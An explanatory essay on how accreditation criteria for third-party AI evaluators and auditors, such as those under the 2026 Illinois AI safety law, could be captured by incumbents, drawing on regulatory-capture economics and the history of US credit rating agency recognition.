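# How Accreditation Criteria for AI Evaluators Can Be Captured Before a Market Forms

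## How a tester or certifier gains legal standing

Accreditation criteria are the conditions an organisation must meet before its tests, audits or certificates count for official purposes. Governments use them in many fields where outsiders check a company's work, such as medical devices and car exhausts, because most people who rely on a certificate cannot repeat the test behind it. AI evaluators are outside organisations that test an AI system or check its developer's safety practices, and several US states wrote rules for them into law in 2026. Such rules can be captured, meaning that people with a stake in them steer them toward their own interest and away from the public's. The stakes are large because the rules determine who gets the work and how strict a tester a company has to face.

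The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, gives the standard for auditors as "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in the safety of the most capable models. An accounting firm, a nonprofit laboratory or a three-person consultancy might meet it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which compares US laws and bills of this kind, finds that the Illinois Act names no authority to decide whether an auditor meets this standard. The developer decides first, when it picks a firm, and the state attorney general, who alone enforces the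 Act, can object only afterwards.

### The chain from statute to user

Older fields fill that gap with a chain of institutions, starting with a legislature that creates the demand for testing. Legislators can require companies to undergo a test or reward those that do, as Connecticut does in a pilot that gives verified companies supporting evidence for civil cases. They often describe the tester with little more than a few adjectives.

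A criteria writer, which may be an agency, a standards organisation or a professional association, then turns the adjectives into conditions that an official can check, such as years of experience, staff qualifications, limits on ownership or a minimum level of insurance. This step sets most of the detail that matters to an applicant.

Next, an accreditor or a designating authority applies the conditions to applicants. It reads their procedures, watches them work, and can refuse or withdraw accreditation or designation. An accreditor assesses whether an applicant is competent and impartial. Designation is a government decision that gives a tester legal standing, whether or not an accreditor has assessed the tester.

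The evaluator tests the company's product or examines its practices. The company provides access and usually pays the fee, and under a client-pays model it also chooses the evaluator. Regulators, courts, insurers, buyers and the public use the result. They may see only a certificate or a summary, so they have to rely on the evaluator's official status instead of judging the evidence themselves.

Kalkar and colleagues, who work in AI evaluation themselves, argue that those who write the rules should not apply them, those who apply them should not oversee themselves, and those who pay for an evaluation should not control its findings. Illinois has almost no intermediate steps between the legislature and the evaluator.

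### Seven terms and five standards

Lawmakers and evaluators use seven words for what happens along the chain, often loosely.

| Term | What happens | Example in US AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | An evaluator measures a system's behaviour by a stated method | Tests of a model before release |
| Auditing | An auditor compares an organisation's records and practices with a set of requirements | The annual audit in Illinois |
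| Certification | An outside body attests that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements | A proposed credential for individual evaluators |
| Accreditation | An authorised body finds a tester or certifier competent and impartial | None yet for AI evaluators |
| Designation | A government gives a tester or certifier legal standing | California's SB 813, through the state's Government Operations Agency |
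| Licensing | A government permits work that the law otherwise closes to the applicant | The FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill, through the Department of Commerce |
| Registration | An organisation enters its details on an official list | California's AB 1405, by 2029 |

Registration can be the weakest of these, because it may not involve any check of competence. The term a bill uses for a legal status also does not always match its effect. Several US laws and bills use "independent verification organization" (IVO) to mean an officially approved outside assessor of AI systems. Ohio's proposed IVO "license" would work as a designation, because it is voluntary and a firm without one could continue evaluating.

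Accreditors in most industries rely on standards from two international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 17011 sets out how accreditors must stay impartial, assess applicants and monitor them afterwards. ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing and calibration laboratories to show that they have competent staff, suitable equipment and valid methods. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. It requires, among other things, that whoever decides on a certificate did not carry out the evaluation. An accreditor working to 17011 would therefore assess a laboratory against 17025 for a stated list of tests, and the accreditation would cover only those tests.

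Two narrower standards are more relevant to AI. ISO/IEC 42006 covers bodies that audit and certify a company's AI management system, meaning its procedures rather than the behaviour of its models. ISO/IEC 17043 covers organisations that run proficiency tests, which score testers on cases with known answers. None of the five standards specifies how to determine whether a frontier model is dangerous.

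### What eligibility criteria ask for

Some criteria concern track record. An earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025), called for a "reputable third-party auditor". Past work is evidence that a regulator can check, and a firm with a reputation has something to lose. Newcomers have neither a record nor a reputation, and AI developers largely control who can acquire them, because only developers can grant the access that the most useful experience requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, while a select few had earlier or deeper access. A rule requiring three years' experience with unreleased models would in effect let the companies being tested decide who is eligible to test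 them.

Hardly anyone objects to requiring technical competence. An evaluator who cannot tell when a model behaves differently under test will give false assurance. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which sets out the AI developer's own criteria, therefore requires an understanding of how evaluations go wrong. But if the criteria writer accepts only a certain degree, a professional licence or a past job at a frontier developer as proof of competence, able people without it will be excluded. That would further narrow a pool that Kalkar and colleagues describe as small and heavily overlapping with the developers' own staff and contractors. They favour proficiency tests, which let an unknown firm prove itself without a long history, and they want teams to include people who know the setting in which a system will operate.

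Independence rules exclude testers who have a reason to please the company. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The version of the Illinois bill that passed the state senate bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, but it allows the developer to pay the auditor as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Stricter rules that also cover friendships and shared offices begin to exclude capable evaluators.

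SE Gyges's newsletter essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would probably have to recuse itself from work on Anthropic under the rules that bind accountants. The essay cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These ties are a fair reason for concern, but they did not stop METR from concluding, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the company's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. An independence test based on accountants' rules might exclude METR, while a test limited to shareholdings would pass a consultancy that earns large fees from the developer.

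Requirements about size and resources also have a sound purpose, because a firm needs staff and money to finish a long assessment and to survive the loss of a client. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as an example of what can happen when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large customers. But a high minimum would exclude all but big firms. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Someone writing criteria with Accenture in mind could set a minimum that no nonprofit would meet. Kalkar and colleagues would scale the requirements to the applicant, so that a small evaluator could offer detailed protocols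 and conflict-of-interest declarations in place of a compliance department.

Security matters because an evaluator with deep access holds secrets that thieves and rival developers want. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information leaked, but it counted both incidents as near-misses and raised its security spending. Such spending is hardest on small evaluators. It also matters who judges an evaluator's security, because a developer that can declare a tester insecure can veto it. Kalkar and colleagues would give the checks to the designating body or to a third party under contract to it.

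Method criteria require an evaluator to follow a recognised procedure. They make results comparable and guard against box-ticking audits, but they exclude good testers when the recognised procedure belongs to one profession. The Illinois Act requires audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards", which is US accountants' existing name for their profession's rules. AI safety has no equivalent standards, so a literal reading favours accounting firms. Kalkar and colleagues would add method requirements only as researchers validate the methods, and would have evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists.

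### Who gains, and how criteria fail

Three kinds of incumbent stand to gain from these choices. Tested companies benefit from evaluators who charge little, protect confidential information and find nothing embarrassing. Existing testers benefit from criteria that match what they already do. Established professions, such as accountancy, law and management consulting, benefit when their credentials count as proof of competence in a new field. These interests sometimes conflict. A developer may want a long list of eligible testers so that it can choose the one it expects to be most lenient, while an existing tester would prefer a short list.

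Criteria can be too narrow or too lax. Narrow criteria shut out able rivals, which lets the remaining firms charge more and leaves their blind spots uncorrected. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, that evaluators who share social circles and ideas about AI risk with developers could form a "monoculture". Lax criteria admit testers who will approve what the client wants. Users cannot tell whether a certificate reflects careful testing, so careful firms get no reward for the extra work and may lose business to careless ones.

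An accreditation rule can be too strict and too lax at once. If an agency requires ten years of auditing experience, and its only independence requirement is a ban on owning shares in the audited company, it excludes every young specialist laboratory but admits a consultancy that sells advice to the company it audits. US law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients, and Kalkar and colleagues would extend the principle to AI evaluators.

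A criterion can exclude a firm for good reason, such as poor security, so exclusion alone does not prove capture. Criteria should be judged by whether they predict better evaluation, but almost nobody has the performance data to show that for AI evaluators.

### The evaluation market in late 2026

Government institutes, nonprofits and, more recently, large consultancies evaluate frontier models. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, received an early snapshot of a model for testing. In October 2026 Anthropic listed METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators, and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* distinguishes three kinds of work: independent evaluations of dangerous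 capabilities, reviews of OpenAI's own methods, and sessions in which subject experts try realistic tasks on a model. An evaluator suited to one kind may not be suited to another, which is a reason to define eligibility by type of work.

Developers pay for much of this evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government money would be better. METR runs on donations, but AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, so even an evaluator that takes no fee depends on them for the models it tests.

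They also decide what an evaluator may see and publish. Six METR employees have employee-like access at Anthropic, and the company can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Within weeks, Anthropic had redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The nonprofit could still state its main conclusions about risk freely and disclose that redactions had occurred. Anthropic said the removed material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but outside readers still have to take METR's judgement on trust.

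There is work and a good deal of money, but several parts of an ordinary market are missing. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators typically worked under one-off confidential contracts, which makes it hard for a newcomer to learn the usual terms. A few developers participated, all voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report, and that funding remained unsettled. Kalkar and colleagues write that there are no criteria or institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators.

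The Illinois duty begins in 2028, but six companies have already signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). On that timetable, the companies will pick their auditors before an accreditor exists to vet those auditors.

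## Why eligibility rules are easiest to shape before a market exists

Accounting firms, consultancies and a few specialist laboratories can already lobby over who may evaluate AI systems, while most of their potential competitors do not exist yet. Economists have long studied how established firms use government rules against newcomers, mainly in older industries such as trucking and air travel. Their theories explain why an evaluator would want strict entry rules and how it might get them. They offer less direct evidence that the risk is greatest before a market forms, and that claim rests on reasoning about who is present when officials write the rules.

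### Why firms seek entry rules

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit, while many economists at the time assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. A government can give an industry money, suppress substitute products, fix prices or keep out new rivals. Because every newcomer can claim a share of a subsidy, Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry, which keeps the gain with existing firms. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

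Voters outnumber any industry and could in principle stop this, but they seldom do. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains why. If a rule costs each of a million customers one dollar, a customer who spends a day fighting it gives up the whole day and gets a millionth of the benefit. Small groups have less of this problem. In an example from the encyclopedia entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008), each firm in an industry of two identical firms keeps half of whatever its own lobbying wins, while each firm in an industry of ten keeps a tenth.

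Large groups can still organise if they offer their members benefits that outsiders cannot get. In Olson's account, American doctors joined their medical association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits, and the association's political power was a by-product. An accountants' association that already collects dues for other services could campaign on AI audit rules at little extra cost. Olson observed that people who want to enter a closed profession almost always lack such benefits to offer one another.

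A firm can also profit from entry rules when its rivals stay in business. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) argues that a firm can profit at once by raising a rival's costs, whereas a firm that cuts its prices to drive out a rival loses money first and may never recover it. A mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that promotes it, and such strategies are often irreversible.

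In their model, the promoter gains if the rule raises the price it can charge by more than it raises its own average cost. If the promoter keeps its output constant, the price rises by

ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ [(1 − s) × η])

where ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), ε measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, η measures how strongly rivals expand output when the price rises, and s is the promoter's market share. A law that compels companies to buy an evaluation pushes ε toward zero, and the price then rises by nearly the full ΔMC. Take an invented security rule that adds $20,000 to a small laboratory's cost per evaluation but only $2,000 to the cost of a consultancy that already has a secure facility. If small laboratories still set the market price, it rises by about $20,000, and the consultancy earns $18,000 more on each evaluation. Required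 testing is therefore a favourable setting for this strategy, because the customers cannot walk away.

These theories mostly concern an industry and its regulator. AI evaluation adds a third party, the evaluator, which does part of the regulator's work. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes regulation as a relationship between a regulator, a target and an intermediary. A tested company can influence the regulator directly, or it can win over the evaluator instead. Evaluators can also influence the regulator for their own benefit, for instance by recommending rules that increase demand for their services or suit the methods they already use. An inspection firm may prefer a rule it can check from documents, because site visits cost more. *Enriching the RIT framework*, also by Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, stresses how much depends on how intermediaries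 are selected and by whom. Eligibility criteria settle part of that selection before any company chooses an evaluator.

### What exclusion is worth

In a hypothetical market, a law requires 50 companies to buy an evaluation every year. Ten qualified evaluators compete for the work and charge $2 million per evaluation, for a total of $100 million a year. An agency then adopts a criterion that only two of the ten can meet, and those two raise their prices by 20 per cent. The companies still have to buy, so the number of evaluations stays the same.

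| Invented figures, per year | Ten qualified evaluators | Two qualified evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid by companies | $100 million | $120 million |
| Cost of doing the work | $95 million | $95 million |
| Total profit | $5 million | $25 million |
| Profit per evaluator | $0.5 million | $12.5 million |
| Price per company | $2 million | $2.4 million |

The criterion is worth $12 million a year to each insider, or $60 million over five years. It costs each buyer $400,000 a year and each of the eight excluded evaluators $500,000. Of the insiders' combined gain of $24 million, $20 million comes from the buyers and $4 million from the excluded firms. The result depends heavily on the price increase. If competition between the insiders held it to 5 per cent, each insider would gain $4.5 million, still 45 times the $100,000 that each buyer would lose.

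Frontier AI has far fewer than 50 large buyers. If five developers bought all the work in the example, each would pay $4 million more a year, and five companies can easily organise against such an increase. In his study of occupational licensing, Stigler reasoned that a small occupation would struggle to obtain a licensing law if it worked for a single industry with few employers, because those employers would resist paying more. Veterinarians, whose main customers were livestock farmers, obtained licensing later in states with many livestock relative to the rural population. Evaluators of frontier models resemble Stigler's small occupation, so by his reasoning they should find it hard to close the market against the developers' wishes.

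Developers might still accept a short list of eligible evaluators, because price is not their main concern. Suppose that failing an evaluation delays a release and costs the developer $100 million, and that a friendly evaluator cuts the chance of failure from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. That evaluator saves the developer an expected $6 million per release, more than the extra $4 million in fees. The developer could therefore accept a short list that included this evaluator, and both could support the same criterion at the expense of everyone who relies on the result. If the list contained only strict evaluators, the developer would have two reasons to oppose it, the higher fees and the greater risk of failure. It might then call for open entry on grounds of fair competition, so support for open entry does not prove good intentions.

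Stigler's evidence for his theory was modest. He described his licensing results as "not robust", and more than half of the statistical relationships he tested were not significant. The United States also dismantled many entry and price rules in trucking, airlines, natural gas and telecommunications during the 1970s and early 1980s, according to a critique of the theory in ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation. If incumbents always controlled their regulators, they would hardly have let this happen, so the theory is better at predicting what firms want than whether they will get it.

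### What is different before the market forms

The eight excluded evaluators in the example lose a total of $4 million a year. If they had been established when the agency proposed its criterion, they could have hired a lawyer, shown officials their work and asked satisfied clients to write in. Before the market forms, most of them have no staff or clients, and some have not been founded. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) models rule-making as an auction in which the firms that gain from a rule must outbid the firms that lose. Future firms cannot bid, so the firms that want a rule can get it for less money before the market forms.

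Incumbents face uncertainty too. If the $100 million market has only an even chance of appearing, the expected prize for each insider falls from $12 million a year to $6 million. A firm may also misjudge which criteria will favour it once evaluation methods have changed. Some will therefore lobby less than they would in a mature market. But they still have something to gain and an organisation that can lobby for it, while a future entrant does not yet have an organisation.

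Officials also depend on incumbents for knowledge. To write a competence requirement for testing frontier models, an agency needs advice from people who have tested them. Developers largely choose these people because they control access to the models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. The chosen testers' advice may be excellent, but officials have few ways to tell which parts describe what testing requires and which reflect one firm's habits.

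According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), large technology firms often promote standards that mirror their internal practices, and call them "best practices", knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to comply. Vague laws make this easier. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics work inside companies, concludes that overly vague regulation will very likely lead to deference to standards that industry offers. The Illinois standard of "demonstrated competence" is similarly vague, which leaves someone to define what counts as competence.

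This can happen even when advisers act in good faith. People tend to value their own training, so an accountant and a machine-learning researcher could each recommend a criterion that excludes the other. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "industry and ideological capture" while standard-setters and accreditors are still new. Ideological capture may be harder to notice, because everyone involved can agree on a narrow view of the problem without any of them profiting from it.

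In an established field, an agency could settle some of these disputes by checking whether licensed inspectors find more faults than unlicensed ones, or whether those with ten years' experience outperform those with two. AI auditing has few such results to compare. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine AI systems as a whole, found that over 66 per cent of the audits in its sample were concepts or proposals. Without results, an official will tend to rely on things that are easy to count, such as years in business, professional licences or the size of an insurance policy, and established firms have more of all of these.

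A restrictive criterion can also prevent the evidence against it from appearing. If only accounting firms may perform official evaluations, no one else builds a record that could show a specialist laboratory would have found more faults. Ten years later, the accountants could cite their experience as a reason to keep the rule. Testing an early criterion therefore requires a deliberate comparison, such as giving eligible and ineligible testers the same systems with known faults.

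### Why early choices last

Legislators often exempt existing firms from a new entry rule, a practice called grandfathering. This avoids disrupting services people already rely on, but it divides an industry into firms that entered before the rule and firms that have to meet it. US trucking shows how long the effect can last. Stigler reports more than 82,000 applications under the grandfather provision by October 1936, soon after federal licensing began. Over the following decades, new applicants kept coming, eventually at more than 5,000 a year, and freight volume grew enormously, yet the number of licensed carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959. Mergers and failures could account for part of the decline, so the figures do not isolate the effect of licensing.

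AI evaluation has few firms to grandfather today, but it will have some once firms are approved under the early criteria. A state might approve three evaluators in its first year and later raise the standard only for new applicants. US regulators did something comparable in the 1970s when they recognized established credit rating agencies as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", and later applicants had to seek the same status.

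Compliance costs can have a similar effect. An evaluator that has spent $2 million on a secure facility and an accreditation process loses part of its advantage if the state drops the requirement, so it may defend a rule that it once opposed. Carpenter and Moss discuss an example from the US textile industry in their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped advocating changes to limits on cotton dust once they had complied, and presumed that the cost of compliance now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss object that the rule might have lasted because American institutions make any policy hard to change, or because the public supported the limits. Similarly, the survival of an accreditation criterion does not prove that evaluators' investment in compliance helped preserve it.

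Other jurisdictions may also copy an early rule, because drafting from scratch takes time and expertise that small legislatures lack. Several US states share wording such as "independent verification organization". Legislators may have copied it, received it from a common adviser or chosen it so that their systems would work together. Drafting records, including California's, may show which. Whatever its origin, shared wording makes an early mistake harder to correct, because an evaluator excluded by one state cannot build a record in another that applies the same criterion.

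### The case for strict rules early

Strict eligibility rules can be justified. A careless evaluator could approve a dangerous model or leak its details, and some of that harm would be irreversible. The list of approved evaluators might also be short because only a few organisations can do the work. Salop and colleagues acknowledge that one rule can both benefit consumers and enrich a group of producers.

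In the invented market, the restrictive criterion costs buyers $20 million a year. If it also lowered the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point, the expected saving would be $100 million a year, five times the extra cost. The public would then be better off even though the insiders would still collect their $24 million. The case for the criterion therefore depends on whether it lowers the risk at all, and whether a less restrictive one would lower it as much. Before a market exists, neither supporters nor critics of a strict criterion can answer these questions with data.

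Waiting for data also carries risk. If a legislature requires evaluations but postpones the criteria, companies choose evaluators by their own standards, and lenient evaluators can win much of the work. By the time an agency acts, those evaluators have clients, employees and money for lobbyists. They can ask for a grandfather clause, warn that strict rules would leave companies unable to comply with the law, and cite their years of work as experience. The forces that make a bad early criterion persist would then help preserve a low-quality market.

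Carpenter and Moss would call this outcome a form of capture if firms deliberately brought it about. They call it "corrosive capture" when firms weaken regulation to escape its costs, and they think most plausible examples from recent decades are of this kind. Earlier theorists worried more about rules that keep new firms out of a market, and AI evaluation is vulnerable to both.

Neither Stigler nor Salop and Scheffman compared industries that wrote criteria early with industries that wrote them late, so the claim that early rules are easier to capture is an inference from their theories. The inference is reasonable because nobody disputes that future entrants are absent when early rules are written. Instead of waiting for a market to form, a legislature would do better to be strict early about what officials can already verify, such as security and conflicts of interest, and to keep disputed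 measures of competence easy to revise. Brundage and colleagues take a compatible view. They think accreditation could set a basic level of competence and then raise it gradually.

### A test for capture

People often allege capture after seeing only that a rule benefits an industry. Carpenter and Moss trace this habit partly to Stigler, who proposed inferring a law's true purpose from its effects. Almost every rule benefits someone, so an investigator who looks for winners will usually find some. Evidence of motive is not enough to prove capture either. In an 1892 letter, the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to keep the new federal railroad commission, predicting that it would come to share the industry's view. Scholars have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence that the commission was captured, but it shows only what one interested observer expected.

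Carpenter and Moss set a higher standard. A claim of capture should define the public interest in a way that others can dispute, show that policy shifted away from it and toward a special interest, and show that the interested party intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Their formal definition refers to the regulated industry, but they allow that other groups can capture a rule. For eligibility criteria, the suspects include existing testers and professions as well as the companies under test. The standard can then be put as three questions:

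1. What should the criterion achieve for the public, and what evidence would show that it fails?
2. Did the rule move away from that aim and toward an identifiable interest, compared with an earlier draft or a workable alternative?
3. Did the interested party knowingly seek the change, and did its efforts plausibly cause an appreciable part of it?

Evidence for the third question comes from drafts, written submissions, meeting records and payments, and is often the hardest to obtain. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which was Stigler's example, may be the American case that comes closest to meeting their full standard, but even there they find that proof of the airlines' intent and influence is still hard to find.

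The second question helps distinguish capture from legitimate expertise. An evaluator that tells an agency to require secure storage may profit from the rule, but the agency can check the reasoning without trusting the evaluator. There is more reason for suspicion if the same evaluator demands a credential it already holds and opposes a proficiency test that would let others demonstrate the same skill. Opposing the test suggests that the evaluator wants fewer testers rather than competent ones, although it may honestly think the test is poor.

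If all three answers point to capture, the charge is well supported. If a criterion harms the public and favours an interest but nobody can show who caused it, the agency should still fix it, but critics should not allege capture. If a firm lobbied for a criterion that serves the public well, it gave useful advice and profited from it. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" in the Illinois Act benefits accounting firms, but that alone does not show that accountants asked for the wording or that it will produce worse audits.

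Finding that a rule was captured also doesn't establish how much damage the capture did. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when the public is still better off with the rule than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the rule were abolished or completely replaced. An accreditation scheme that unfairly excludes a few good laboratories but still keeps out incompetent ones would be weakly captured. Distinguishing weak capture from strong requires a record of what approved testers found and missed, which older testing industries have built up over decades.

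## Recognition and track-record requirements in credit rating

Credit rating agencies publish opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Moody's, S&P and Fitch have dominated the US business for decades, and from 1975 until 2007 a vague eligibility rule helped protect them from new rivals. Comparing ratings with later defaults gives researchers evidence of how the rule affected the quality of ratings.

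Before 1936, according to an article in Competition Policy International, credit rating agencies sold manuals of ratings to investors, nobody had to use them, and several firms followed Moody's into the market. In 1936, US bank regulators barred banks from buying "speculative" bonds, which gave the agencies' opinions regulatory force.

### An undefined term in a capital rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, gave ratings another official use in 1975. Its net capital rule requires brokers to hold capital against losses on the securities they own. A broker deducts a percentage of each holding's market value, called a haircut, from its net worth. The SEC allowed a smaller haircut on bonds that eligible agencies rated highly, because such bonds were usually easier to sell and less volatile. Under hypothetical haircuts of 7 and 15 per cent, a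 broker holding $100 million of bonds would deduct $7 million if an eligible agency rated them highly and $15 million if only an ineligible one did.

To be eligible, an agency had to be a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO). According to the SEC's *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003), the word "recognized" was meant to ensure that the ratings were credible and that the market reasonably relied on them. Without such a condition, a broker could have found a friendly agency to give its bonds top ratings. But the SEC did not define "NRSRO", and its staff treated Moody's, S&P and Fitch as NRSROs from the start.

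That shortcut was workable for a rule about brokers' capital, but other rule-makers then borrowed the term. The SEC used NRSRO ratings to limit what money market funds could buy, and state legislatures, foreign regulators and drafters of private contracts adopted them too. Congress put the term into a 1984 law on mortgage securities without defining it, which the SEC took as a sign that the term had come into general use. Nobody wrote the criteria, even as each new use made the status more valuable.

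An agency that wanted NRSRO status had to seek a no-action letter, in which SEC staff said they would not recommend enforcement against a broker that treated the agency's ratings as NRSRO ratings. The staff considered an applicant's finances, procedures and independence from the companies it rated, but gave most weight to its reputation. The SEC (2007) later described the test as whether the "predominant users of credit ratings" in the country recognised the agency as an issuer of credible and reliable ratings. The staff had no deadline for answering, and critics complained that the process lacked transparency.

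### How recognition became circular

Suppose a new agency wanted to rate corporate bonds in 1990. Most companies would decline to pay for its ratings, because the ratings would not reduce the haircut for a broker holding the bonds, and a money market fund could not count them toward its limits. With few clients, the agency would publish few ratings, and few investors would learn to rely on it. The SEC staff would then find that the main users of ratings did not recognise it. At a U.S. Senate hearing before Congress changed the system, one speaker called this an obvious dilemma, since a firm needed national recognition to get the licence and needed the licence to gain that recognition.

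A few agencies built the reputation they needed for NRSRO recognition in markets where that status mattered less. Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS) was already established in Canada, and A.M. Best had long rated insurance companies. A new specialist had no reputation from another market to draw on. An AI law that requires a "reputable" auditor, as the earlier Illinois bill did, would similarly favour large consultancies, which can bring a reputation from other work.

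The SEC could have asked for better evidence by checking whether an agency's low-rated companies defaulted more often than its high-rated ones. An agency can publish ratings for years without official status, and anyone can then make this comparison. Defaults are rare, so a small agency would need many ratings to provide strong evidence. Still, this test would have measured accuracy directly, while recognition depended on the opinions of established users, who had little reason to try the firm.

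### From three agencies to ten

The staff did occasionally recognise newcomers. By 2003 they had added four agencies to the original three, but the SEC noted that all four had since merged with or sold themselves to other NRSROs. According to an archived SEC list, DBRS received its letter in February 2003 and A.M. Best in March 2005. The SEC's *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* (2005) therefore counted nine firms that had ever held the status and five that still did.

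| Date | NRSROs | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3 | SEC staff accept Moody's, S&P and Fitch |
| January 2003 | 3 | Four agencies have joined, and mergers have absorbed them all |
| March 2005 | 5 | DBRS and A.M. Best have joined |
| September 2007 | 7 | Two Japanese agencies have joined, and all seven register under a new law |
| June 2008 | 10 | Egan-Jones, LACE Financial and Realpoint have registered |
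| December 2024 | 10 | HR Ratings and Demotech have joined, one Japanese agency has left, and Realpoint's successor has combined with DBRS |

Ten agencies also appear in SECFilingData's *Form NRSRO-CE Filings*, a list of annual certifications from March 2026. The number has therefore changed little since 2008, although the system for admitting agencies is very different from the one that produced three NRSROs in 2003.

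### What the 2006 Act changed

The SEC had tried to fix the system before Congress acted. It asked for comments in 1994, and in 1997 it proposed to list the attributes of an NRSRO and create an application process, but the proposal stalled for years. Enron's collapse in 2001 embarrassed the agencies, which had called the company a good credit risk until four days before it declared bankruptcy. The SEC consulted again in 2003 and proposed another definition in 2005. Congress then passed the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006.

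The Act replaced the no-action letters with registration. An applicant needed at least three consecutive years in business as a rating agency and written certifications from at least ten qualified institutional buyers, which are large professional investors such as insurers and pension funds. These investors could not be affiliated with the applicant, and each had to confirm that it had used the agency's ratings for at least three years. At least two certifications had to cover each class of ratings the agency wanted to register, such as ratings of insurers or of government debt.

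This was still a track-record test, but a much easier one to meet, because ten investors could vouch for an agency that most of Wall Street had never used. The U.S. Code's *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations* also requires applicants to submit statistics on how their ratings have performed over short, medium and long periods. In 2010, Congress dropped the requirement that an agency have been in business for three years, but kept the certifications. The change had little practical effect, because investors cannot have used an agency's ratings for three years unless the agency has existed that long.

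The Act grandfathered agencies that had received a no-action letter before August 2006, exempting them from the certifications. The exemption covered the five existing NRSROs, while every later applicant had to find ten investors. It probably excluded nobody, since Moody's could easily have found ten willing investors.

Congress also requires the SEC to grant registration or open proceedings to decide whether to refuse it within 90 days of receiving an application. The proceedings must normally end within 120 days of the application, but the SEC can extend them by up to 90 days for good cause. The SEC can refuse an agency that lacks the money or management to produce ratings with integrity, but it cannot regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

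The new procedure admitted firms that had waited under the old one. The SEC's *Comments on Proposed Rule* lists Egan-Jones, a small agency founded in 1995 that sold its ratings to investors, among the commenters on the 1997 proposal. The agency registered in December 2007. The SEC's *Current NRSROs* shows that LACE Financial registered in February 2008, the Mexican agency HR Ratings in 2012, and Demotech, which rates insurers, in 2022.

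Egan-Jones also shows how a track-record requirement can tempt applicants to exaggerate their experience, so even open entry requires someone to check their claims. In 2008 the firm added asset-backed securities and government debt to its registration. In a case settled in 2013, the SEC found that the firm had misstated its experience rating both, and barred it from those classes for at least 18 months. The firm applied to return to them more than a decade later. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reports that the SEC doubted whether the firm had adequate financial and managerial resources. The SEC declined the application in August 2026, and Egan-Jones (2026) said it expected to address any concerns.

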